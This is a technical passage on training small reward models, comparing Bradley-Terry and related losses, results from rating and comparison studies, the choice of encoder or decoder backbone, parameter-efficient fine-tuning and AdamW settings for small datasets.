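The hinge loss, which Minni and colleagues used for captioned images, is max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin. Every comparison with a margin below 1 contributes the same gradient with respect to the margin, and the others contribute none, so training doesn't keep widening margins that are already large enough. The loss also discards information about how contested a pair is. Its average is lowest at a margin of 1 whether 60% or 95% of annotators prefer response A, whereas the corresponding Bradley-Terry margins are 0.41 and 2.94. A model trained with hinge loss can rank responses well, but its margins don't translate into probabilities.

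Some annotators also record how strongly they prefer a response. Let s be that strength, with 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Meta's Llama 2 reward models used s as a target for the margin:

L = −log σ(m − s).

Llama 3 dropped the term because, as Lambert reports, its benefit diminished as the models were scaled up. Wang and colleagues proposed the scaled Bradley-Terry loss instead, which uses s as a weight:

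L = −s log σ(m).

It has the same effect as including a "much better" comparison three times in the dataset. Their worked values show how the two versions differ when the annotator's label is "much better":

| Margin | Bradley-Terry | With target margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 |
| −1 | 1.313 | 4.018 | 3.940 |
| −3 | 3.049 | 6.003 | 9.146 |

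Wang and colleagues object that the target version puts a high loss of 2.127 on a comparison that the model already orders correctly, which could push the model away from correct predictions. The gradients only partly support this. At a margin of 1, both losses push the scores further apart, with similar gradient magnitudes of 0.88 for the target version and 0.81 for the scaled one. They differ more at the extremes. At a margin of 3, the magnitudes are 0.50 for the target version and 0.14 for the scaled one, and at −3 they are 1.00 and 2.86. Compared with the scaled version, the target version therefore devotes more of the training to widening margins that are already correct and less to reversing serious errors.

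The scaled loss may also tolerate annotation errors better, since annotators probably make more mistakes on close pairs, which get the least weight. Wang and colleagues call this a likely side benefit but don't test it separately. However, when a confident annotator makes a mistake, it counts three times.

### Labels that are sometimes wrong

When a developer expects some share ε of the labels to be wrong, label smoothing builds that expectation into the loss:

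L = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

With ε = 0.1, the example with a margin of 0.5 has a loss of 0.524 instead of 0.474, and the force drops from 0.378 to 0.278. The force reaches zero at a margin of 2.20, where the model's probability is 90%, and beyond that point it pulls the scores back together. Smoothing therefore prevents margins from growing without limit. It doesn't identify which labels are wrong, and a label that strongly contradicts the model still has almost its full effect, with a force of 0.893 instead of 0.993 at a margin of −5.

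Christiano and colleagues assumed instead that people answer at random 10% of the time. The probability of a label with margin m is then 0.9σ(m) + 0.05, and the loss is its negative logarithm. At a margin of −5, the size of the gradient with respect to the margin falls to 0.107, because a label that surprising is more likely to be a random answer. This reduces the influence of careless annotators, but it also weakens the correction of the model's own confident mistakes, which is a real risk on a small dataset, where early scores are unreliable.

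If several people have judged the same pair, using their votes is better than assuming an error rate. When four of five prefer A, the developer can replace 1 − ε with 0.8 for that pair, and the loss is lowest at a margin of log 4, or about 1.39. The model then learns to give similar scores to responses that split the vote, while unanimous pairs keep their full effect.

### Squared error on ratings and on raw pairs

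If annotators rate each response separately, the model can learn the ratings by minimizing mean squared error, (r − g)², where r is the model's score and g is the rating. The ratings fix the zero point and the scale, so a predicted 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 means the same thing for every prompt. A developer can then discard all responses below a threshold, which Bradley-Terry scores don't support.

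Comparisons don't include target scores, but a one-output classifier in the Transformers library still defaults to squared error when it receives labels. If a developer splits each comparison into two rows, labels the preferred response 1 and the rejected one 0, and runs the standard training code, the model is trained to output those two numbers as scores.

Squared error with targets of 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the rejected one can penalise a correct ordering more than a wrong one. If the preferred response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, the order is correct, but the squared errors are 4 and 1, for an average of 2.5. If they score 0.45 and 0.55, the order is wrong, but the average is only 0.30. The Bradley-Terry loss is lower for the correct ordering, at 0.127 compared with 0.744. Squared error also gives contradictory targets, 1 and 0, to a response that was preferred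 in one comparison and rejected in another.

Training with this error runs smoothly and the loss goes down. The only sign in the log is the first loss, which is about 0.5 instead of the expected 0.69 when all scores are near zero. The fix is to call the model without labels and compute the loss from its two scores outside the model.

### A matched comparison of ratings and preferences

Ratings and comparisons usually come from different datasets, so it is hard to tell whether the loss or the data made one reward model better than another. Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of label for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response on five attributes, including helpfulness, and then chose which response in each pair was better and by how much. Three to five people judged each pair.

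The researchers kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and averaged them. They removed the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 comparisons, 6,766 of them for training. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with the strength of preference, at 0.90. But annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, so the comparisons added detail that the five-point scale had missed.

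The base model was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with a linear head on the last token of the response. The test was RewardBench, whose overall score is the average of its four categories. The Chat-Hard category has the closest comparisons, between good and great answers.

| Training | Overall | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
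| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry with target margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings first, then Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Ratings first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons work about equally well if the loss uses all the information in the labels, and that combining them works best. They raised the best model's score to 94.1 by moving its weights further in the direction the second stage had moved them, after trying nearly thirty step sizes.

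Most of these differences are too small to rely on. RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons. If all counted equally, a score near 92% would have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, and the difference between two independently tested models would have a standard error of about 0.7. Testing both models on the same items usually reduces that error, while giving small categories the same weight as large ones increases it. The 0.3-point gap between ratings and scaled Bradley-Terry is well within this error. The 1.2-point gap between the plain and scaled losses suggests that scaling helps, but the plain loss did better on reasoning by 1.9 points.

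The selection procedure adds further uncertainty. For each entry, the researchers tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints from each run and reported the highest RewardBench score. They therefore chose and evaluated the models on the same test set, and they reported no error bars or repeated runs. One check gives a rough idea of the variation. When the researchers removed 42 of about 10,000 prompts because they overlapped with RewardBench, the best model without extrapolation dropped from 93.7 to 93.3. Whether leakage or chance caused the drop, it is larger than the gap between ratings and scaled comparisons.

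The results of combining the two stages are more informative because they have a plausible explanation. Converting the ratings into comparisons for the second stage gave 92.9, no better than the ratings alone, which makes sense because the converted pairs contain no new information. Reversing the order, with comparisons first and ratings second, gave 92.2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the first stage's scores, which ranged from about −35 to 5, far outside the 0 to 4 scale that the second stage had to fit. Filtering seems to have mattered about as much as the choice of loss. Keeping the pairs with wide disagreement lowered the best score by 1.0 point, and also using every annotation, not just the three most similar, lowered it by another 0.4.

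A later NVIDIA dataset shows that the data can matter much more than the loss. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 pairs for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, covering general questions, science, code and thirteen languages other than English. They used the scaled Bradley-Terry loss because of the earlier result and did not compare losses again. They also stopped using RewardBench, where the best models had scored above 95%. Some of its items contain clues unrelated to quality, such as correct mathematical answers that appear in a box while the incorrect ones use a different format.

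With the same loss and the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, accuracy on a harder test called RM-Bench ranged from 73.5% after training on the code pairs alone to 82.4% after training on the multilingual pairs alone. Training on everything gave 78.5%. The multilingual set had only 8,063 pairs before the removal of ties, a fifth of the data. Much of its advantage came from lower sensitivity to length. Replacing a concise wrong answer with a wordy one lowered the multilingual model's accuracy from 84.7% to 78.3%, and that of a model trained on the three English sets from 84.6% to 59.8%. On another test, JudgeBench, the English model scored higher, with 73.7% against 69.4%. A pairwise loss rewards whatever feature predicts the annotators' choices, so it cannot remove a preference for length that is present in the labels.

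All of these models have 70 billion parameters. The experiments did not compare the losses on an encoder with a few hundred million parameters, where using strength of preference could help more or not at all. A team that already has strength labels can try the scaled loss with little extra work, but the evidence is too weak to justify collecting labels just to use it.

### Is Bradley-Terry needed if only the order matters?

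The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the preference rate between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, each difference is 1.10, and the model adds them to predict that 90% prefer A to C. Real preferences may not fit this assumption. Suppose three annotators rank the same responses as A, B, C, as B, C, A, and as C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three responses get the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. Changing the loss doesn't help, because one score per response can't represent a cycle.

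In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Sun, Shen and Ton accept single scores but question whether they need to come from the Bradley-Terry model. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would select the same response. The paper calls preserving this order "order consistency", and the Bradley-Terry loss is one of several ways to achieve it.

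Their alternative is an ordinary binary classifier. It sees one response at a time and predicts whether that response won its comparison, and the classifier's output before the sigmoid serves as the score. For a preferred response with score a and a rejected one with score b, the classifier's loss is

log(1 + e^−a) + log(1 + eᵇ) = log(1 + e^−a + eᵇ + e^−(a − b)).

The Bradley-Terry loss, log(1 + e^−(a − b)), lacks the two middle terms, so it is always smaller than the classifier's loss. Reducing the classifier's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the Bradley-Terry loss. This approach is practical because it works with any standard classifier, including decision trees fitted to the vectors of a frozen encoder.

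The classifier learns how often a response wins, which depends partly on its opponents. If every response to a prompt faces opponents from the same pool, stronger responses win more often and the classifier ranks them correctly. Otherwise, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose four responses to one prompt have true scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The response with score 1 is compared with the strongest response 90% of the time, the response with score 0 is compared with the weakest 90% of the time, and their remaining comparisons are with each other. The response with score 1 then wins 31.5% of its comparisons and the response with score 0 wins 68.5%, so the classifier ranks the worse one higher. The Bradley-Terry loss accounts for the opponent's score and, given enough comparisons, recovers the true order. This matters for any dataset that pairs a strong generator's responses with a weak generator's,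 because a classifier can learn to reward the source of a text instead of its quality.

RLHF also depends on the gaps between scores, not just their order. With the penalty described earlier, the ideal generator multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the score and β the weight of the penalty. With β = 1, scoring 1 point more than another response multiplies a response's relative probability by 2.7, and scoring 9 points more multiplies it by about 8,100. Stretching the scores while keeping their order would leave best-of-n unchanged but could make the generator produce almost nothing except its top-scoring response.

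HelpSteer2-Preference found similar results for ratings and comparisons, which fits Sun and colleagues' view that several losses can recover a usable order. With a few thousand comparisons, though, the Bradley-Terry loss has an advantage over a classifier that doesn't depend on its theory of human choice. It uses only the difference between the two scores, so anything that adds the same amount to both, such as the topic or difficulty of the prompt, cancels. A classifier has to learn from limited data that those features don't predict the winner.

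## Which pretrained model should be used, and how much of it should be trained?

Whatever loss is used, a reward model can't give two responses different scores if the network represents them the same way. A small reward model therefore depends heavily on its pretraining and on how much of the network the developer then trains.

### What pretraining adds

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested the value of pretraining in a video game. They had trained a 103-million-parameter transformer on 9,875 hours of recorded play to imitate human players, then refined it on 300 selected runs. In the part of the game they studied, a player crosses an island to one of three launch pads. They recorded 2,400 runs by their agent, and a program ranked them. Runs that reached a chosen pad came first, then those that reached another pad, then those that reached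 none. Within each group, shorter runs ranked higher.

The researchers trained two kinds of reward model on these rankings with the Bradley-Terry loss. One passed the game images through the pretrained agent and used the transformer's output at each of 100 time steps. The other multiplied the pixels of each image by a fixed random matrix. In both, they trained only a small head on the comparisons. On pairs from 1,400 held-out runs, the model that used the agent exceeded 90% accuracy with about 100 training comparisons. The random-matrix model did worse at every dataset size, and its accuracy varied widely.

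This was an easy case because the labels followed an exact rule and contained no human disagreement. The control was also weaker than an untrained copy of the agent would have been, because it had no transformer and gave the head half as many numbers per time step. Part of the gap may come from this difference in architecture. Still, the experiment shows that a small head on a frozen pretrained network can learn a clear-cut preference from very few labels.

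### Encoders trained on human comparisons

For text, OpenAssistant compared several encoders as scalar reward models on four datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers that an OpenAI model wrote with the help of a web browser. The others are the Reddit summaries, a synthetic set of instructions and responses, and Anthropic's dialogues, in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies. The model card gives these validation accuracies, in per cent:

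| Encoder | WebGPT | Summaries | Synthetic | Anthropic dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 59.3 | 68.7 | 99.9 | 54.3 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 59.1 | 66.8 | 99.9 | 54.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, first model | 61.1 | 72.2 | 99.9 | 55.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, second model | 61.6 | 71.5 | 99.9 | 69.3 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xxlarge | 58.7 | 73.3 | 99.8 | 66.7 |

The two DeBERTa-v3-large models start from the same encoder and differ by less than one point on the first three datasets, but by 13.6 points on the dialogues. Training data is the likely reason for the gap. The later card lists all four datasets for every model, but OpenAssistant's original card for the first model has no results for the dialogues, so that model was probably not trained on them. If so, a model trained on many human judgements of answers and summaries ranked chatbot replies only slightly better than chance, and adding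 dialogue comparisons fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy on the other datasets.

Encoder size had a smaller effect. Moving from DeBERTa-v3-base to the first large model added 2.1 points on WebGPT and 5.4 on summaries. DeBERTa-v2-xxlarge, with about 1.5 billion parameters, was the best on summaries and the worst on WebGPT. Its 73.3% on summaries is close to the 73% rate at which OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on a sample of that data, so a better encoder may not score much higher. The synthetic column doesn't distinguish between the encoders, and OpenAssistant suspects that a surface pattern in the data reveals the preferred response.

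WebGPT is hard for smaller encoders too. In *Reward Model pretrained on openai/webgpt_comparison*, an individual developer, theblackcat102, trained four of them on 80% of that dataset alone and validated them on the rest. Accuracy was 56.2% for RoBERTa-base, 57.0% for ELECTRA-base, 57.9% for RoBERTa-large and 58.8% for ELECTRA-large. The developer's model card is the only source for these figures. If the validation set had about 2,900 comparisons, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the ranking of the four is uncertain. The large version did beat the base version by about 1.7 points in both families.

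The validation losses are more worrying than the accuracies, since RoBERTa-base finished at 0.71 and ELECTRA-base at 0.70, while a model that gives every response the same score gets 0.693. Both models ranked responses slightly better than chance, but their implied probabilities were worse than always guessing 50%. That is typical of overconfidence, and theblackcat102 notes that the models overfit easily with this loss. The card attributes the low accuracy to small models' lack of world knowledge and points out that OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion parameters. This explanation is plausible for factual answers, but the 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa did no better on WebGPT than ELECTRA-large.

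### Tiny Reward Models

The ModernBERT models in *Tiny Reward Models* scored much higher, but they are a different kind of reward model and were evaluated on a different test. Pan gave the encoder an instruction, both responses and an unfinished sentence about which response was better, and the encoder filled in a masked 0 or 1. The encoder was pretrained to fill in masked tokens, so this design can reuse the pretrained output layer and doesn't need a new regression head.

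She trained a separate model for each domain and also one large model for all three:

| Domain | Comparisons | Layers frozen, 400M model | Accuracy | Layers frozen, 150M model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 182,500 | 26 of 28 | 78.8 | 2 of 22 | 73.5 |
| Reasoning | 54,600 | 12 of 28 | 91.2 | 17 of 22 | 83.3 |
| Safety | 42,100 | 7 of 28 | 89.3 | 12 of 22 | 78.4 |
| All three | 279,200 | 5 of 28 | 75.6 | – | – |

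The conversation data combined Anthropic's dialogues, WebGPT and part of a collection called Skywork. The reasoning data came from Skywork alone, and the safety data from Skywork and PKU-SafeRLHF. The models are small, but even the smallest training set had 42,100 comparisons.

These are not scalar reward models, because the encoder does not score responses individually. Pan calls the conventional head, which uses the first token's vector or the mean vector, "suboptimal" but gives no figures for it, so it is unclear how close a scalar version would come to the 86.4% average. A third design, which labelled every token as part of a preferred or rejected response, also did worse.

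Her results table includes one scalar encoder, OpenAssistant's second DeBERTa-v3-large. It scored 82.8% on conversation, 4 points above her specialist, even though it scores each response without reading the other. It scored 73.4% on safety and only 38.5% on reasoning, well below chance. None of the four datasets it was trained on focuses on mathematics or code, while Pan's reasoning specialist was trained on 54,600 reasoning comparisons. This difference in training data could explain much of the reasoning gap, and we can't tell from the table how much comes from reading both responses.

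Pan suspects that conversation was hard for her encoders because, unlike large decoders, they had not already been trained on conversations. One pass of training on a set of OpenAssistant conversations raised her conversation score from 78.8% to 83.9%. She also averaged the specialists' weights to get one general model, but it did not perform well across all three domains.

### Forty decoders on the same data

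In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) compared forty chat decoders with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters as base models, training them all on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data. They trained each model twice, once on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss and once to predict ratings on several attributes with a squared-error loss. For the second version, they combined the predicted ratings into one score with a weighted sum. They chose the learning rate separately for each model and tested on RewardBench.

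More than half of the top thirty RewardBench entries at the time used a Llama 3 model, so the researchers measured how much a developer could gain by switching to another model of similar size. They report gains of 3% to 14%, which appear to be percentage points. When trained on ratings, Llama-3.2-1B scored 67.8 and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 78.6. Among the largest models, Llama-3-8B scored 84.3 and Gemma-2-9B scored 88.1. But models in the same group can still differ a lot in size. Gemma-2-2B, which beat Llama-3.2-1B by 14.3 points when trained on comparisons, has about twice as many parameters (2.6 billion against 1.2 billion).

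The effect of size is easier to see within one family. These are the scores of the Qwen2.5 models trained on ratings:

| Parameters | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 89.9 | 45.6 | 51.9 | 48.4 | 59.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 92.7 | 56.4 | 80.7 | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| 3 billion | 92.7 | 63.4 | 82.0 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| 7 billion | 94.7 | 72.8 | 87.8 | 90.7 | 86.5 |

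The smallest model did well on easy conversations but was close to chance on everything else. Tripling its size added almost 20 points overall, more than the next two size increases combined. Apart from DeBERTa-v2-xxlarge, the encoders discussed above are about the size of the smallest model or smaller. The study included no encoders, so they may not show the same drop in accuracy at small sizes.

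Training on comparisons gave much lower scores than training on ratings. Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.1 with comparisons and 86.5 with ratings, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 56.9 and 77.7. The 70-billion-parameter models in HelpSteer2-Preference showed no such gap. The comparison models may have scored lower partly because they had too little training. One pass over fewer than 7,000 comparisons in batches of 64 gives about 106 updates, while two passes over roughly 20,000 rated responses give more than 600. The rating models also used both kinds of label, because the weights that combined their attributes came from a search on held-out comparisons. The result is weak evidence against comparisons, but it suggests that a recipe for a 70-billion-parameter model may not suit a small one.

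Running forty models through this process took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so Ahrabian and colleagues looked for a way to predict the best base model from published benchmark results. Scores on several benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with reward-model performance. The most consistent benchmark was ANLI, which tests whether a statement follows from a passage, using items that people wrote to fool earlier models. Some correlation is expected because larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks. The models that scored highest on a benchmark also often weren't the best reward models.

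A formula picked the top models more accurately by combining the number of parameters with scores on four benchmarks: two for coding (MBPP+ and HumanEval+), one for recognising toxic text (ToxiGen) and one for following instructions (IFEval). Its top five to ten models overlapped with the true ones 18% more on average than those of the best single benchmark. But the researchers fitted the final formula to all forty models and seem to have measured the overlap on the same forty, so it may do worse on new models. The coding and instruction-following tests also require generated text, so they don't suit encoders. ANLI doesn't require generated text, so a developer could use it to shortlist encoders, although the researchers didn't test this.

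Earlier fine-tuning of the base model also matters. With ratings, the plain Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9, while Tulu 3, a version trained to imitate good responses, scored 84.2. Further training on preferences lowered the score to 81.6, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 80.2. For a developer who chooses a decoder, the checkpoint from the imitation stage is therefore worth trying if the publisher has released it. The evidence for the later decline comes from one model family, but Pan's gain from training on conversations also suggests that earlier training on the right kind of text helps.

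### Encoder or decoder?

None of these studies trained an encoder and a decoder of similar size on the same comparisons with the same head, so there is no direct answer. The head itself is no obstacle. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, a scalar head on a decoder has the same structure as a classifier on BERT's first token, except that it reads the last token. The closest available comparison uses RewardBench scores for models with roughly half a billion parameters:

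| Model | Type | Training data | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's second DeBERTa-v3-large | Encoder | Four comparison datasets | 73.4 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Decoder | HelpSteer2 ratings | 54.7 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Decoder | HelpSteer2 ratings | 51.9 | 48.4 |

The encoder scores higher on safety and lower on reasoning. Anthropic's dialogues include many comparisons about harmful requests, which would help with safety, so the pattern may reflect the data rather than the type of model.

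theblackcat102 found two sizes of GPT-2 "not stable" on WebGPT and reports no such problem for the four encoders. That is a one-line remark about a decoder from 2019. Developers still use small decoders for this purpose. *CRISP* (2026), a project on judging whether answers are culturally appropriate, put a linear head on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B and trained all the weights of both.

For short English texts, an encoder with 150 to 400 million parameters is a reasonable first choice because it takes little compute to run and the OpenAssistant results show that the design can work. For mathematics or code, the Qwen2.5 results suggest that a decoder with at least 1.5 billion parameters is a better choice. For long responses, ModernBERT is a better candidate than BERT or DeBERTa because its pretraining included inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. In every case, it is worth trying a model that was trained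 on similar text before a larger one that wasn't.

### How much of the model to train

Full fine-tuning trains every weight in the network. A developer can instead freeze the lower layers at their pretrained weights and train only the upper layers and the head. The usual reasoning is that the lower layers hold general information about language that training on a small dataset can only damage.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the change in a different way. It keeps a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

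W′ = W + BA.

If W is 768 × 768 and the rank is 8, B is 768 × 8 and A is 8 × 768. Together they have 12,288 trainable numbers, compared with 589,824 in W. B normally starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged pretrained model. DoRA, the method that Pan used for reasoning, also separates the length of each column from its direction:

W′ = m × (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖.

The division gives every column a length of 1, and the learned numbers in m then set the lengths. After training, a developer can merge the result of either method into a single matrix, so scoring takes no extra time.

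The most restrictive option is to freeze the whole pretrained model and train only the head. The table below shows the options for BERT-base, which has 12 layers and a width of 768. The last column assumes 5,000 comparisons.

| What the optimiser can change | Trainable parameters | Per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 109.5 million | 21,900 |
| Top four layers, pooling layer and head | 28.9 million | 5,800 |
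| DoRA, rank 8, on query and value matrices, plus head | 314,000 | 63 |
| LoRA, rank 8, on the same matrices, plus head | 296,000 | 59 |
| Linear head only | 769 | 0.15 |

Each layer uses query and value matrices, among others, to compute attention. In every row but the last, the model has enough parameters to memorise the labels, but it may not do so. Full fine-tuning with small steps and few passes keeps the weights close to their pretrained values, and a model with fewer trainable parameters can still overfit if it trains for long enough.

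Even a linear head can memorise a very small dataset. Its margin is w·(h₁ − h₂), where w is the head's weight vector and h₁ and h₂ are the pooled vectors of the preferred and rejected responses. With 700 comparisons and a width of 768, setting every margin to 1 gives 700 equations in 768 unknowns. These have a solution unless some of the difference vectors are linearly dependent, even if the labels are random. The Bradley-Terry loss then keeps falling as w is scaled up, so the weights never converge. A penalty on the squared size of the weights prevents this. Jelley and colleagues needed such a penalty to keep their reward model from giving extreme scores to the best and worst runs.

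There is little direct evidence on which restriction works best. Pan reports that DoRA clearly outperformed full-rank fine-tuning on reasoning, but doesn't say by how much. Her adapters had a rank of 128, which for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix leaves about a quarter as many trainable parameters as the full matrix, a much milder restriction than rank 8. Her best settings for freezing show no pattern. For conversation, the best settings froze 26 of 28 layers in the large model and only 2 of 22 in the small one. For reasoning and safety, the best settings froze more layers in the small model than in the large one. The search varied the learning rate, frozen layers, adapter rank and instruction wording all at once, and Pan left separate tests of each to future work, so her settings are poor defaults for another dataset.

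### Frozen models and stored vectors

Training only a head can also fail because the model learns too little. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *Or Else*, needed a reward model that used little compute for reinforcement learning experiments on a single consumer graphics card. They froze Llama-3.2-1B, stored its weights in 4-bit precision and put a head with one hidden layer on the vector of the last real token. The head reduced the vector's 2,048 numbers to 512 and then to one, which gave it about 1.05 million trainable parameters. They trained it on 8,000 of Anthropic's comparisons for three passes.

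The model ranked only 60% to 61% of comparisons correctly, a figure the researchers describe as in-sample, meaning it was measured on the training data. The head had 131 parameters per comparison, enough to memorise many labels, yet it barely fitted them. Its accuracy on new comparisons is likely to be no higher. OpenAssistant's second DeBERTa-v3-large reached 69.3% on held-out dialogues from the same collection, so a model can learn more from the collection's labels than this one did, though OpenAssistant may have used far more of them.

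Several things could have caused the poor fit. A decoder's last vector is used to predict the next token and may contain little usable information about which reply people prefer. The low precision may have removed some detail, and three passes may have been too few. Rane and colleagues did not test these explanations separately because they were studying the learning algorithm, not the reward model. They acknowledge that the reward model's preference signal is noisy.

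The same approach worked for the game agent because pretraining had taught it to steer towards the launch pads, and the labels depended mainly on which pad it reached. Human preferences between two chatbot replies, however, depend on many features, and a frozen model may not represent all of them in a form that a small head can use.

Freezing the pretrained model makes training faster because its vectors never change, so a developer can compute them once, store them and train any number of heads on them. The 20,000 vectors for 10,000 comparisons, at 768 numbers each, take up about 61 megabytes in 32-bit precision. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) recommends this method for research on reward models because it reduces the computation needed to repeat an experiment and makes training more stable. With 10,000 training samples and 4,000 test samples, decision trees on stored vectors took 8 seconds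 on an ordinary processor. A reward model based on GPT-2 took 879 seconds on a graphics card and more than two hours on a processor. The pretrained model must still run once on every text to compute the vectors, and once on each new response to be scored later.

This speed makes a frozen encoder with a linear head a useful first experiment, even if the final model will be different. A developer can repeat it with several encoders and both pooling rules in an afternoon, then use the accuracies on training and held-out comparisons to choose the next step. If the head can't fit the training comparisons, as in Rane and colleagues' case, the frozen vectors probably lack the necessary information, and the developer should try adapters or unfreeze the top layers. If the head fits them almost perfectly but does poorly on held-out ones, training more parameters is unlikely to help, and it is better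 to try a stronger weight penalty.

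## Which optimiser settings work on a small dataset?

A regression head on stored vectors trains in seconds, so a developer can easily try many settings. Training the encoder as well makes each run take much longer, and a small dataset allows few updates to make up for poor settings.

### An AdamW update

Most of the runs described here use AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that handles weight decay separately. For every trainable weight θ, AdamW keeps two running averages. With gradient g and the usual constants, they change at each step as follows:

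m ← 0.9m + 0.1g
v ← 0.999v + 0.001g².

The first average is the momentum. It covers roughly the last ten steps, so the parts of the gradient on which batches disagree tend to cancel. The second average tracks the squared gradient over roughly the last thousand steps. The weight then changes by

θ ← θ − α[m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λθ],

where α is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v̂ scales the step for each weight separately. A weight with gradients around 0.001 moves about as far as one with gradients around 1.

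The hats on m̂ and v̂ stand for bias correction. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. To correct this, AdamW divides m by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵗ at step t. At the first step, m is 0.1g and v is 0.001g². The correction restores them to g and g², so the weight moves up or down by α. Without it, the weight would move by 0.1/√0.001, or 3.2 times α. The uncorrected step would then grow, because v approaches its corrected value more slowly than m does. With a steady gradient, it would peak at about 6.6 times α near step 12 and still be 4.0 times α at step 63.

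Weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction αλ per step. With a peak learning rate α of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.01, both common values, 1,000 steps at half that rate shrink a weight by only 0.01%. If the encoder is frozen and the head needs a meaningful weight penalty, λ has to be much larger.

### Why the first steps are risky

The gradient reaches the encoder through the head's weights w, which start out random, so the encoder's first updates depend partly on a random direction. Small starting weights keep the first loss near 0.693, but they don't make these updates smaller. AdamW divides out the size of the gradient, so every encoder weight still moves by about the learning rate α.

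The head takes many steps to become useful. Suppose the pooled vectors of two responses differ by about 0.5 in each of 768 entries. Random head weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 give margins of about 0.28. One update to the head at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ can change the margin by at most 768 × 0.5 × 0.00002, or 0.0077. The head therefore needs at least 36 steps before its learned contribution to the margin is as large as the random one.

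Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually from zero to its peak, so the encoder changes very little while both averages are based on only a few batches and the head is close to random. A developer who has already fitted a linear head to stored vectors could also start from that head, which would remove the random direction. This is reasonable, but the studies below did not test it.

The original BERT code left out bias correction, and several popular libraries copied it. Two studies from 2020 showed how much this harmed training on small datasets. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained the 24-layer BERT-large with 50 random seeds on each of four tasks. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, 48% of the runs without bias correction ended below 55% accuracy, close to guessing. The correction greatly reduced the variation between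 runs.

In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) found that in failed runs the gradients in the lower layers had almost vanished, while the top layers kept changing. They saw no instability in the smaller BERT-base. They also note that bias correction works like an additional warm-up, since it lowers the step size most at the beginning. Hugging Face's library switched to the corrected version in July 2019, and PyTorch's AdamW includes it, so the missing correction now mainly affects people who reuse old scripts.

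### Counting the steps

With 2,000 comparisons and a batch size of 32, one epoch (a full pass through the data) has 63 updates. A 10% warm-up then lasts six updates, fewer than the roughly ten over which momentum averages the gradient. The table shows how the number of updates changes with batch size and epochs.

| Batch size | Updates in 1 epoch | In 3 epochs | In 10 epochs | 10% warm-up, 3 epochs |
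|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 250 | 750 | 2,500 | 75 |
| 16 | 125 | 375 | 1,250 | 38 |
| 32 | 63 | 189 | 630 | 19 |
| 64 | 32 | 96 | 320 | 10 |
| 256 | 8 | 24 | 80 | 2 |

Larger batches give steadier gradients but fewer updates per epoch. Gradient noise falls only with the square root of the batch size, so going from 16 to 64 comparisons halves the noise but removes three quarters of the updates. A warm-up copied from a large project can also be too long. A 500-step warm-up would take two full epochs at batch size 8, and in a three-epoch run at batch size 32 the learning rate would never reach its peak.

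*RENEW* (2026), a study of world models (networks that predict what an action will do), provides indirect evidence that lost updates matter. With a fixed budget of 10,000 labels, comparing two candidates at a time gave 156 updates, while comparing eight gave only 22. The loss of updates outweighed the richer information from each group of eight. The task has little in common with scoring text, but a fixed label budget limits the number of updates in the same way.

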